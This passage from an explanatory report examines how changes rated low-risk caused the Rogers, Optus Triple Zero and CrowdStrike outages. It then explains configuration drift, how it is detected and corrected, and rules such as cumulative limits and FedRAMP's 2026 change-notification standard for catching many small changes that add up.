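The number of changes accounts for only part of that delay. Engineers normally reached the routers through the network that had just failed, so they couldn't read the error logs at first, and Rogers had to send some of them to the equipment. Many also relied on Rogers phones to talk to each other. Xona never learned how many changes Rogers had made that night, because the company didn't confirm the details of them all. Xona advises other operators to limit the number of changes in a single window.

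### The new algorithm

Rogers has since replaced its algorithm with a two-step method that considers more factors. Xona found that the new method would have classed the deletion of the filter as a "restricted" change and rated it High, so it would have needed a stricter audit and approval from the company's technical hierarchy. Laboratory testing now counts towards lowering a change's rating. This is better than the old method because the team has to produce some evidence before it gets lighter treatment.

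The assessors called the algorithm complex, thought that only use would show how well it worked, and advised Rogers to keep auditing and updating it. They couldn't assess how thorough the laboratory tests were or how closely the laboratory matched the live network. They also pointed out that even if a general framework includes testing, the detailed process under it can still waive testing for a low-risk change, as happened in 2022.

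A method written after an outage can be expected to catch the change that caused it. A harder test would be to run the algorithm on several years of past changes, without giving it the outcomes, and count how many harmful and how many harmless ones it rated High. The harmless ones matter because a method that sends every change to senior engineers would also catch the filter change.

### Optus: fifteen upgrades and a different procedure

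The Optus outage blocked calls to Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number. Nokia was upgrading 18 firewalls for Optus, and the first 15 upgrades went well. During the sixteenth, shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers isolated the equipment without first rerouting its traffic. Ordinary calls soon went through by another route, but most emergency calls didn't. Over almost 14 hours, only 150 of 605 attempts to call Triple Zero connected, according to articles from the newsletter CommsDay republished by TelSoc, an Australian telecoms association. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* links the outage to multiple deaths.

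Kerry Schott led an independent review for the Optus board, which published it in December 2025. The review lists ten mistakes, two of them about classification. Nokia had labelled the change "no impact" and "urgent", although preparation for it had begun on 5 August. The configuration database listed the firewall as low risk. As a result, the work skipped a deeper engineering review and didn't go before the senior change advisory board.

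The 15 successful upgrades were a poor guide to the sixteenth. Only six of them involved the same kind of firewall, an IX firewall, and staff hadn't isolated the equipment in any of those six because upgrading an IX firewall doesn't normally require moving traffic. For the sixteenth, an Optus engineer had doubts and chose to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution".

Isolating equipment is safe only if its traffic has another route. In iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade*, Optus chief executive Stephen Rue said staff should divert the traffic, lock the equipment, upgrade the firewall, unlock the equipment and then bring the traffic back. The instructions Optus sent to Nokia didn't clearly include the diversion. Nokia then chose a procedure from 2022 that didn't automatically include it either, although staff had used a newer procedure at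 the same exchange a few weeks earlier. Three peer reviewers missed the omission. The project had never tried this combination of steps on this kind of firewall before.

This may explain the "no impact" label, which fairly described the work as staff had done it six times before, until somebody added the isolation step. Rogers' algorithm lowered the rating because of earlier successes, but this explanation for Nokia is a guess, because nobody has established why it chose its labels.

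### Hochstein's criticism of the review

In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein criticizes the Schott Review for not examining why the labels were chosen. Hochstein quotes the review's conclusion, which blames the mistakes on carelessness about a critical service and poor discipline in following procedure, and replies that whoever chose the labels must have had a reason that made sense at the time. The review also describes Nokia's reasons for using the 2022 procedure as "unclear" and does not explore them further.

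Hochstein notes that the engineer who did the work followed the procedure correctly, and that colleagues had selected and checked it, yet the review still lists this as a mistake. Hochstein slightly overstates the case in saying that none of the ten mistakes was a failure to follow the process. The first on the list is that some engineers missed the meetings held to assess the work, and attending them was presumably part of the process. Hochstein also concedes that Schott may not have had access to the people who knew the answers.

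The main criticism still seems right, and it matters for what Optus does next. Replacing the person who chose the label might help if they were careless, but if they copied it from the previous IX upgrade, or the form offered no better choice, the next person will probably do the same.

Optus's leaders have mostly blamed individuals. Rue told senators that the outage was "totally personnel failure" and not a failure of controls, according to Information Age's *Deadly wrong Optus grilled over fatal Triple Zero outage*. The chairman promised financial penalties and some dismissals. Schott had suggested that poor morale in Nokia's offshore operation might discourage staff from challenging errors, and the threat of dismissal seems unlikely to make them more willing to do so.

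### A timer, and the alerts nobody followed up

An earlier fix probably made the outage worse. When a phone can't make an emergency call through its own network, it should switch to another company's. An Optus timer controlled how long a phone kept trying before it looked for another network. Optus had cut the timer from 600 seconds to 10 so that some Google phones, which couldn't reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call, could retry sooner. Other Australian networks used between 150 and 600 seconds.

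Schott found that the timer was the only significant difference between Optus and the other networks in how they handled emergency calls. The short setting appears to have made phones less likely to reach another network, though the details are still uncertain. In laboratory tests, Apple and Samsung phones behaved differently, and some phones wasted time searching for 3G networks that no longer existed. Optus has set the timer back to 600 seconds. Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together, and that seems to have happened with the shorter timer and the isolated firewall, both of which were meant as precautions.

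Staff had several chances to notice the failures. Alerts began within minutes, but Nokia assumed that the work had set them off. Because the change was labelled "no impact", any alert about calls during the work was evidence that the label was wrong. Checks after the work also showed call failures rising, but nobody noticed. Optus tracked Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in the affected states. Nokia had also split the job across two nights, so the equipment stayed locked for about 14 hours instead of about six.

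Optus now monitors emergency call failures round the clock and makes test calls every day in each state and territory, according to iTnews' *Optus takes on 450 staff to address triple zero crisis*.

Australia's telecoms regulator, ACMA, also formally directed Optus in late 2025 to provide information about its outage procedures and its testing before system changes (ACMA, *Action on telco consumer protections*, 2026). In July 2026, ACMA (2026) took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court, alleging that it had failed on 1,005 occasions to give callers access to the emergency service and carry their calls. If all were proven, the theoretical maximum penalty would be about A$251 million, at up to A$250,000 for each contravention. Optus (2026) told investors it was reviewing the claims and would respond in due course. The case concerns whether emergency calls got through, so it may never establish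 why Nokia called the change "no impact".

### CrowdStrike: the field that earlier updates didn't use

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

The company released updates in two ways. New versions of the program went through extensive testing and a gradual rollout, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. The faulty update was instead one of the small data files that told the program what new attacks looked like, which went to all customers at once after an automatic check. This lighter process made sense because protection against a new attack is worth more if it arrives quickly.

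CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published in August 2024, traced the crash to a mismatch between a new type of detection rule, which had 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The company introduced the type in February, stress-tested it on 5 March and released four rules of that type in March and April. These did no harm because they all accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a new rule that required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, accessed memory outside the list and crashed the computer.

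In a preliminary review five days after the outage, CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the new rules: the testing in March, its trust in the automatic check, and the success of the earlier rules. CrowdStrike already used the lighter path for files of this kind, so the successes hadn't created it, but they were part of its case that these rules needed no further checks.

All three reasons had the same gap, because nothing in the process had compared the 21 fields with the 20 values that the program supplied. The March test and the four earlier rules had left the 21st field open, and the automatic check assumed that the program would supply 21 values.

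CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many machines couldn't restart normally, and staff often had to repair them one at a time. The company now releases these files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. If it had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

### Whose record was it?

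| | Rogers, 2022 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Optus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier successes | Five phases of the same project | Four rules of the same type | 15 firewall upgrades, six of them on the same kind of firewall |
| What was new | Staff deleted a routing filter | A rule used the 21st field | Staff isolated the equipment without diverting traffic |
| What the change skipped | Laboratory test, higher approval | Gradual rollout | Engineering review, senior board |
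| What would probably have caught it | A laboratory test with both makes of router and a realistic number of routes | Installing the file on one Windows computer | Test calls to Triple Zero from the affected area |

All three companies had succeeded with changes that resembled the one that failed but didn't use the part that went wrong. A reviewer could have checked for this by asking what the new change did that the last successful one hadn't. At Optus, comparing the request with the IX upgrade of 4 September would have revealed the isolation step immediately. At CrowdStrike, the difference was a single field, which a reviewer could easily have noticed and thought harmless, so the comparison would mainly have helped engineers decide what to test.

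More reviewers might not have helped, since three people had already checked the Optus procedure. A few test calls to the emergency number would have been more reliable, because about three in four emergency calls were failing. If calls failed independently, three test calls would have had a 98% chance of including at least one failure. Tests using ordinary numbers would have missed the problem because those calls were getting through.

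All three outages followed a run of successes, which isn't surprising. If each step in a long project has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that the first five steps all succeed is 0.95^5, or 77%, even if nobody relaxes any checks. The successes matter at Rogers because they lowered the risk rating, and the lower rating removed the laboratory test.

These cases, like the accidents in aviation and spaceflight, are known because they ended badly, so they can't show how often standard changes or changes rated low-risk fail. Rogers' old algorithm may have lowered the ratings of thousands of changes, almost all of them harmless. Judging the algorithm would require the number of changes it rated Low, the number of those that failed, and the same figures for similar changes that kept a higher rating.

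An organization could avoid Rogers' mistake and still take past success into account. It could count only earlier changes that used the same steps on the same kind of equipment, and let them lower the estimated likelihood of failure but not the estimated damage. Under such a rule, a phase that deleted a routing filter would have started again at High risk, however well the previous five phases had gone.

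## What is configuration drift, and how is it found and corrected?

Configuration drift is a growing difference between a system's actual configuration and its recorded or intended one. Earlier successes are weak evidence that a standard change is still safe if the system has changed since then without anyone noticing. Software can find a lot of drift and correct some of it automatically. But it compares the system with the current record, so it can't detect a large change that staff made gradually through approved edits to that record.

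### Where drift comes from

Configuration drift is the way running servers become increasingly different over time (Morris, 2012, *Configuration Drift*). Two servers that a team sets up identically on Monday can differ by Friday if someone fixes a fault on only one of them. Morris wasn't sure whether the term was original or came from Puppet Labs.

Most fixes made outside the official route are sensible. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with a major cloud provider to explain why engineers make them. During an incident, they use whichever tool is quickest. When tuning performance, they would rather click a button than write and deploy code for every trial setting. When diagnosing a fault, they switch on extra logging. Drift begins when nobody adds the change to the record afterwards, which can easily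 happen after an emergency.

Drift can also exist from the start. *RIVA* (2026) points out that a cloud provider's software sometimes creates a resource with a missing or wrong setting and reports no error.

Automatic updates can change systems without anyone requesting the change. On 10 June 2025, a daily operating system update restarted the networking service on the servers that run OpenAI's models and deleted their network routes. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, according to OpenAI's incident report. On the same day, an update that staff should have disabled caused a similar failure at Heroku, which hosts other companies' applications. Heroku (2025) reports up to 24 hours of downtime for many customers. Its engineers found the missing routes by comparing healthy servers with unhealthy ones, but took almost eight hours to trace them to the update, which presumably wasn't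 in any change schedule. Both companies then turned off the automatic updates.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

A deployment that misses some servers also causes drift. On 1 August 2012, one missed server cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

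The eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Starting on 27 July, staff installed new code to replace it. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one server. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag then started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

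Power Peg split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares without retesting Power Peg, so the eighth server never stopped sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 orders into about four million trades. Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but the orders that used the flag apparently began only on 1 August, so the code hadn't been tested on them before then.

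From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders carrying the flag kept arriving and now triggered Power Peg on those servers too. The rollback probably removed the drift between the eight servers, but it left all of them in the wrong configuration.

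The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could have prevented the loss. A program could have done that check in seconds by comparing the files on all eight servers, but someone would still have had to read its alert.

### The detection loop

Finding and correcting drift takes five steps: declaring the intended state, reading the actual state, comparing the two, classifying each difference, and then either restoring the system or updating the record.

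For the first step, many teams use infrastructure as code, which means describing servers, networks and access rules in text files that software can carry out. The best-known tool is Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp. Take the payment database from the earlier example, at the time when only five servers could reach it. In simplified form, its file might read:

```
payments_database
  allowed_servers: checkout-1, checkout-2, refunds, accounts, backup
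  memory:          32 GB
  owner_label:     finance
```

One night the database keeps crashing. An engineer doubles its memory, gives a sixth server, debug-1, access to help find the cause, and corrects an out-of-date label. The crashes stop, but the engineer doesn't update the file to match these changes.

In the morning, a colleague runs `terraform plan`. Terraform reads the current settings from the cloud provider and compares them with the configuration file. It also keeps a state file, which lists the resources it manages and the settings it last found. According to HashiCorp, the resulting plan previews the changes that would make the resources match the configuration. The database doesn't change until someone applies the plan.

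This plan would list three changes: remove debug-1, cut the memory back to 32 GB and restore the old label. Applying all three would probably bring back the crashes, so someone has to consider each difference separately.

| Setting | File | Actual | Severity | Decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed servers | 5 | 6, including debug-1 | Critical | Restore the system | 5 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 64 GB | High | Update the record | 64 GB |
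| Owner label | finance | payments | Low | Update the record | payments |

The colleague updates the record by editing the memory and the label in the file. A new plan then contains only the removal of debug-1, which is safe to apply. Terraform also has a "refresh-only" mode, which HashiCorp recommends after intentional outside changes. This mode updates the state file but not the engineers' own file, so the next ordinary plan would still include cutting the memory.

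The severity ratings in the table follow those of tfdrift, a tool presented in *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026). The tool rates changes to access as critical, changes to computing capacity or stored data as high, changes to labels as low, and all other changes as medium by default.

Sorting differences matters because most are harmless, and people stop reading long lists of harmless alerts. Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes to a test system, 34 of which imitated autoscaling, in which software adds or removes servers to match demand. Reporting only high and critical differences cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept seven of the eight changes that affected security. (The paper reports this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%.) Ignoring the autoscaling changes would have cut the alerts to 28 and should have kept all eight, so a team might do better to start with that.

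The tool also rates a difference by the kind of setting, not by its new value, so opening a firewall to one more printer would get the same rating as opening it to the whole internet.

### Running the loop continuously

A plan detects drift only when somebody runs it. Some teams therefore have software repeat the loop all the time, which is called continuous reconciliation. They keep the declaration in Git, a widely used version control system, and treat it as the authority on what should be running. *Accelerating Control Systems with GitOps* (2025) describes how this works with Flux, a tool for Kubernetes, which runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Flux monitors the Git repository and automatically applies any update to the cluster. Argo CD, a similar tool, also compares the live cluster with the files in Git.

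To change the system, an engineer edits a file, a colleague reviews the edit, and the software applies it. A rollback can be as simple as restoring an earlier version of the file. If automatic correction is on, the software undoes any manual change the next time it compares the system with the file.

### Repairing servers or replacing them

The idea behind these tools is older than Git. In the 1990s Mark Burgess developed cfengine, a program that repeatedly moves servers towards a described state, as part of an approach that Burgess called computer immunology. Its rules are convergent, which means that repeating them does no harm. For example, a rule that a file must contain a certain line adds the line only if it is missing, whereas a simple instruction to add the line would add a second copy if it ran twice.

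*Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) divides all methods of managing servers into divergence, convergence and congruence, and gives a question for recognizing each.

| | What happens to the servers | Question to ask | Telling answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | They drift away from the baseline | How do changes reach live servers, new servers, and servers that were off at the time? | A different method for each |
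| Convergence | They move towards a baseline that describes only part of each server | How many files does the tool manage? | A few hundred or fewer |
| Congruence | They match a complete description | How would you rebuild your oldest, most complex server? | Unattended, in about an hour, restoring only users' data from backup |

Traugott and Brown thought convergence was much cheaper and more reliable than divergence, but they noted that a convergent tool manages only some files. Two servers can therefore behave identically today and still differ in an unmanaged file that next year's update depends on. Because nobody knows which files future updates will need, nobody can tell when convergence is complete.

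Their answer was to build every server from the same starting point and then make the same changes in the same order. Order matters because later changes can overwrite earlier ones. If two programs install different versions of a shared file, the server keeps the one installed last. Traugott had helped write one of the few tools that worked this way, so they weren't neutral, but the problem they described still exists. *Configuration Synchronization* (2013), an article on Martin Fowler's website, estimates that teams concentrate on defining the 5% to 20% of a server that matters most to them. They can't define everything that shouldn't be there, because the list would be endless.

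A team can avoid much of this work by regularly replacing its servers with fresh ones built from a standard image, which gives drift little time to accumulate. *Configuration Synchronization* calls these phoenix servers. The stricter version is the immutable server, which nobody changes after it starts. To install a patch, the team builds a new image, starts new servers from it and shuts down the old ones.

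OpenAI recovered from its 2025 outage by re-imaging the affected servers, and Heroku promised to make its infrastructure immutable. Replacing a server works well when it holds no data that must be kept. It is harder with a database, and it doesn't help if the fault is in the image.

### How common is drift?

Drift is probably very common, but the available figures mostly measure its causes or people's impressions of it. The best figures come from *State of DevSecOps* (2025), a report by the monitoring company Datadog, which used activity logs from Amazon's cloud service for March 2025. The report found that 80% of organizations used at least one infrastructure-as-code tool and that at least 38% set up production resources by hand. If both figures cover the same organizations, at least 18% used such a tool and also set up resources by hand, since only 20% had no such tool.

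The 38% figure is conservative because Datadog counted an organization only if it found one of nine manual actions in every account it monitored for that organization. But a manual action causes drift only if it leaves the system different from the record, and the logs don't show how often an engineer updated the file afterwards.

Firefly, which sells software for managing drift, surveys practitioners. Bhagvanthakur cites its 2024 report for the claim that two-thirds of organizations experience measurable drift every week. Firefly's *The State of IaC 2025* (2025) found that fewer than a third monitor drift continuously, and that the rest mostly deal with it once it causes a problem. The two-thirds figure could be too low, because organizations that don't look for drift can't know how much they have, but Firefly has an obvious interest in a high figure. In Firefly's next survey (2026), only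 17% of teams described their automation as "Automated" or "Self-healing".

A better measure would be the share of settings that differ from the record on a given day, across many organizations, and how long those differences last. None of these sources gives it. Yang and colleagues tested their system on 372 cases of drift, but they had created the cases themselves.

### What detectors miss

Terraform doesn't look for resources it doesn't manage. Suppose an engineer uses the cloud provider's website to create a second copy of the payment database for a test. That copy isn't in the configuration file or the state file, so the plan won't include it, even if anyone on the internet can read the copy. Eight of the nine manual actions in Datadog's study create something new in this way.

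Other tools scan the whole cloud account for unrecorded resources, but Yang and colleagues note that the constant requests this requires can exceed the provider's limits. Their system, NSync, instead reads the provider's log of every change. AI agents then infer what the engineer was trying to do and write the matching edit to the declaration. The first edit was right in 80% of the test cases, and at least one of three attempts was right in up to 97%.

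Even an edit that matches the log exactly can be a mistake, because the log records what someone did but not whether they had permission. If a tool like this added an attacker's new firewall rule to the intended configuration, later checks would not report the rule as drift. A person should therefore approve each edit, or at least those that affect access.

Teams also set detectors to ignore some fields. A team that uses autoscaling will usually exclude the number of servers, since it changes all day. If someone then sets the number to 400 by mistake, the detector won't report it. According to HashiCorp's *Continuous validation*, the company's drift detection also leaves out outside changes that don't conflict with the declared configuration.

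Sometimes the scan for drift doesn't run. In Bhagvanthakur's test environment, 80% of scans failed at first because files were missing, and 15% still failed after a fix. A team could easily mistake a failed scan for one that found no drift.

### When automatic correction does the damage

In mid-2016, engineers at the discussion site Reddit were moving the system that kept track of which servers were working. They stopped the autoscaler so it wouldn't interfere. About a third of the way through the move, the configuration tool Puppet did its half-hourly run, found the autoscaler off and restarted it. The autoscaler was still reading the old tracking system, where the moved servers appeared dead, so it terminated them. According to a talk that InfoQ transcribed, Reddit lost about a third of its servers. Replacements started automatically, but the new cache servers were empty, and the databases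 behind them couldn't handle the extra load.

Puppet had worked correctly, because the declaration still specified a running autoscaler. The engineers could have changed the declaration first or paused Puppet during the move. Reddit's remedy was a new autoscaler that will not act on a large number of servers at once, which would limit the damage even if someone forgot to take either step.

Automatic correction is also dangerous when the record is wrong. In September 2010, Facebook had a system that replaced invalid settings in its cache, a store of temporary copies, with fresh ones from central databases. Someone then changed the central copy of a setting to a value that the software treated as invalid. Every machine using the setting tried to fix it by requesting a new copy from the databases, which together received hundreds of thousands of requests a second. Facebook had to take the whole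 site down to stop the cycle, and the outage lasted about two and a half hours. The company switched off the correction system afterwards (Facebook, 2010).

Automatic correction therefore seems best suited to small, familiar differences where the record is very likely to be right. For anything else, alerting a person and letting them decide is slower but safer.

### Forty approved edits and no drift

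Suppose the company with the payment database keeps its firewall rules in Git, a colleague reviews every edit, software applies each one within minutes, and nobody changes anything by hand. Over two years, staff use the approved template 40 times, each time adding one server to the list.

| | Servers declared | Servers with access | Drift reported | Servers added since the board's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
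| At launch | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After 20 approved edits | 25 | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| After 40 approved edits | 45 | 45 | 0 | 40 |
| After someone adds one more by hand | 45 | 46 | 1 | 41 |

The detector reports no drift at any point in those two years, and it is right, because the system always matches its declaration. It then raises an alert about the 46th server, which accounts for one of the 41 that the board never considered. The total departure from what the board reviewed has two parts:

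actual − reviewed = (actual − declared) + (declared − reviewed)

In the last row, the total change is 46 − 5 = 41, but a drift detector measures only 1 of that, because the other 40 came from approved edits. Terraform's help text describes the refresh-only check as a comparison with the result of the most recent apply, so each approved edit moves the point of comparison along with the system.

Better discipline doesn't solve this problem. A company that makes every change through reviewed files will have very little drift, and managers may take its clean reports as evidence that the system is still the one they approved. Continuous reconciliation would even preserve the accumulated access, because if a security engineer removed ten unneeded servers from the live firewall by hand, the software would put them back.

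*Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) distinguishes tools such as Flux and Argo CD, which keep a cluster aligned with its deployment files, from its own system, Archer, which compares the cluster with a separate model of the intended architecture. A check like Archer's could catch the 40 extra servers, but only if somebody had written the limit into the model and staff didn't raise it with every request.

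The company has the information it needs because Git still holds the original file with five servers. Red Hat's *Tracking Configuration Drift* describes an older Red Hat product that could compare each snapshot of a system with either the previous snapshot or a fixed baseline. Comparing with the previous snapshot would have reported one new server 40 times, while comparing with the baseline would have reported 40 new servers, as long as the baseline was the last state the board had reviewed and nobody had reset it since.

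## Which rules catch the combined effect of many small changes?

The most direct way to catch small changes adding up is to compare the system as it would be after a proposed change with its last reviewed state, and to require a new review if the two differ by more than a set amount. This is called a cumulative limit. US guidance on medical devices uses a version of it. The main US federal rules for cloud services and government computers don't require one, but organizations that follow them can add their own.

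### The payment database with a limit of ten

In the earlier example, the board reviewed a payment database that five servers could reach, and staff then used an approved template 40 times, adding one server each time. The template could include a condition that lets an engineer add a server only if the new list would differ from the reviewed baseline by no more than 10 entries. Otherwise, the request would become a normal change and go to the board.

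The first ten requests go through as before, and the eleventh goes to the board. If the board approves all 11 additions, the list of 16 servers becomes the new baseline and the count starts again.

| Request | Servers if it goes ahead | Difference from previous state | Difference from reviewed baseline | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | Standard change |
| 10 | 15 | 1 | 10 | Standard change |
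| 11 | 16 | 1 | 11 | Board review |
| 12 | 17 | 1 | 1 | Standard change |
| 22 | 27 | 1 | 11 | Board review |
| 33 | 38 | 1 | 11 | Board review |
| 40 | 45 | 1 | 7 | Standard change |

A limit on the difference from the previous state would never trigger a review, because that difference is always one server.

At each review, the board needs to look at all 11 servers, not only the one that went over the limit. Unrelated routine work, such as renewing a certificate, can continue in the meantime.

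A lower limit means more reviews and less unreviewed access. Over 40 requests, a limit of 4 would produce eight reviews, a limit of 10 three, and a limit of 20 one. With a limit of 10, the unreviewed changes can form at most 45 pairs, compared with 780 for all 40 changes, so fewer pairs could interact badly.

Software can do the counting. If the company keeps its firewall rules in Git, it can mark the version that the board reviewed and have a program compare every proposed edit with it. Only the board should be able to move the mark, because otherwise an engineer in a hurry could reset the count. The program should also read the rules on the live firewall, so that it counts servers that someone added by hand.

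### Why removals must not cancel additions

After the first review the baseline is 16 servers. Suppose staff then remove ten of them and add ten others. The total is still 16, so a rule that looks only at the total finds no change, but the board has reviewed only six of the servers that now have access. Counting item by item avoids this:

differences = entries added + entries removed

That counts the swap as 20 differences, so the board would have seen it at the eleventh. Removing access usually makes a database safer, although it can break a tool that relied on that access. A company could reasonably set a separate, looser limit for removals, but it shouldn't subtract them from the additions.

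Each entry should also include the server's location and permissions, because a list of names would not show changes to them. For example, the list would stay the same if a server called "reports" moved from the company's data centre to a rented machine, or gained permission to read card numbers as well as totals.

Comparing a system's state at two times misses any change made and reversed between them. If a server gains access to payment data on Monday and loses it on Friday, comparing the states before and after won't show the change, though the server may have copied every payment in between. Counting uses of the template would catch it, but would also count harmless changes that staff quickly reversed. For access to sensitive data, that drawback seems acceptable.

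### When each review moves the baseline

Even with the limit, the database can grow to 45 servers, but in larger steps. Over three reviews, the board raises the baseline from 5 to 16, then 27, then 38. Each increase is 11 servers, but as a percentage of the previous baseline it falls from 220% to 69% to 41%, so each looks milder than the last. The board can also treat its earlier approvals as precedent, which is how NASA's flight reviews came to accept more and more damage to the shuttle's O-rings.

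One remedy is an absolute ceiling that a review doesn't reset. It works best when there is a specific reason for the number. For example, the database's connection limit leaves room for only 20 servers. Security risk may justify a lower ceiling. At the earlier 1% yearly risk per server, a company that accepts at most a 10% chance of losing control of at least one server in a year can have only ten. That ceiling would stop the sixth request, well before the limit of 10 differences applied.

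People will press to raise the ceiling. If the board that approves new servers can also raise it, the ceiling soon becomes another moving baseline. It would be better to let whoever is responsible for the payment data decide, and to require a written reason. Many things that accumulate, such as network complexity, also have no obvious number to cap.

The other remedy is to review the system periodically against its original purpose. For example, the owner of each server might have to explain once a year why the server needs the database, and a server without a good reason would lose access. Owners will tend to say they need all the access they have, so it helps to check which servers have connected in the past three months.

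Suppose a review finds that 36 of the 40 added servers need only daily totals. The company builds one service that supplies those totals and nothing else, connects it to the database, and disconnects the 36 servers. Ten servers then have direct access: the original five, the remaining four of the 40, and the one running the new service. On the same assumptions as before, the yearly chance that attackers gain a route to the payments falls from 36% to just under 10%.

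### Other rules and what they cost

A company can cap the number of uses in a given period. A cap of five a quarter would catch a project that asked for 12 servers in one week. But it would have let all 40 requests through if they had arrived evenly over two years. It would also delay harmless work in busy months, and teams would soon learn to wait for the next quarter.

Grouping requests by project would reveal a plan like the one for live sales figures, but a team that wants to avoid review can leave the project number blank. Grouping by shared component is harder to evade, because software can count every change to the payment database, regardless of team or template. Without that count, four templates with a limit of 10 each would allow 40 differences. The count will still miss some changes if the configuration database is out of date.

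An expiry date means someone has to reread the template. After 12 months, that person might notice that "internal" had come to include rented servers. But staff working at an even pace would already have added 20 servers by then, so expiry after ten uses would work better here. With yearly expiry, reviewers of a catalogue of 300 templates also have to handle more than one renewal every working day, and a reviewer with that workload may start approving them without reading them.

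An organization can also exclude some classes of change from pre-approval, whatever their record. Candidates include new access to card data and any edit to filters that protect core routers, like those at Rogers. This suits changes that can do great damage in a single use, but it is a less efficient way to control gradual growth. If a board of ten people spent 15 minutes on each of the 40 requests, it would use 100 person-hours and still see the servers one at a time. Three one-hour reviews of the accumulated changes would take 30 person-hours.

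Conflict checks compare the dates and systems of planned changes, so they would catch the clash between the payroll upgrade and the network team's new switch. The average firm in the FCA's review made about 96 changes a day, which form 4,560 pairs, so a check has to flag only the pairs that share a component. Conflict checks also can't find a clash between two settings that staff changed three months apart.

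In a configuration audit, auditors check the live system against its records. Audits find unrecorded changes and servers that nobody owns. But like a drift detector, an audit against only the current records misses the combined effect of recorded changes, so auditors also need a copy of the last reviewed baseline. Audits take a lot of staff time, and if they are yearly, a problem can remain for most of a year.

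### FedRAMP's 2026 rules for cloud services

FedRAMP is the US government's scheme for certifying cloud services for federal agencies. Under its older process, described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, agency officials had to approve all significant changes in advance except routine ones. In April 2025 a draft of the new rules, *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, called the old process a "devastating bottleneck" that raised costs and held back security improvements. The final rules, launched in June 2026, mostly replace approval with notification.

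A significant change is one likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider of a cloud service works through five questions in order:

1. Is the change significant? If not, these rules don't apply.
2. Would it change the certification class of the whole service, meaning the level of assurance from A to D? If so, the service needs a new assessment.
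3. Is it a routine recurring change?
4. If not, is it transformative, meaning that it brings substantial new risks that need a deep assessment?
5. If not, it is adaptive.

The last three classes carry very different duties.

| Class | Example | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular patching | None | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Replacing a managed database with a similar one | No notice | Notice within 10 business days, with any new risks |
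| Transformative | Moving large amounts of agency data to another data centre | Notice of initial plans at least 30 business days ahead, and of final plans at least 10 ahead | Notice within 5 business days of finishing and again within 5 of verifying the result; new user documentation within 30 |

The provider should also bring in an outside assessor before a transformative change if a person needs to judge the change's security. In an emergency, the provider can make the change first and supply the notices and assessment afterwards. Providers must keep records of how they classified their changes, along with 12 months of past notices. Certified providers could adopt the rules from 4 July 2026 and must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period after that.

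The rules neither forbid a provider from splitting a large change into small ones nor require anyone to add up the effects of earlier changes. FedRAMP's revisions of 13 October 2026 only linked two of the rules to related security controls.

The order of the questions widens this gap. A provider decides whether a change is routine before considering whether it is transformative, and FedRAMP gives "updating firewall rules" as an example of routine work. A provider that ran the payment database could therefore add 40 servers without notifying any agency or reaching the question about substantial new risks.

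A strict reader might object that FedRAMP (2026) defines "regularly" as at set intervals and following a documented plan, which doesn't describe requests that arrive whenever a team wants data. On that reading, the 40 additions would be adaptive, and agencies would receive 40 notices, each sent after the addition was made. Most providers will probably follow the example rather than the definition.

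The rules give somewhat more protection against splitting a project into smaller changes. One test for a transformative change is whether the work needs its own planning and budget, so an honest provider would probably treat a data-centre move as one change even if it moved one server at a time. The April 2025 draft went further and required providers to use the most serious type likely to apply, but the final rules dropped that wording. A companion draft, FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, made the provider "solely responsible" for choosing the type, and the provider still makes that choice under the final rules.

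The main safeguard is an independent assessment, usually every year. FedRAMP can also ask for a provider's classification records, which an official could use to work out the total. FedRAMP's definition of drift would suit this purpose, because it covers deviations from the "intended and assessed state", not just the intended one.

### What NIST's controls require

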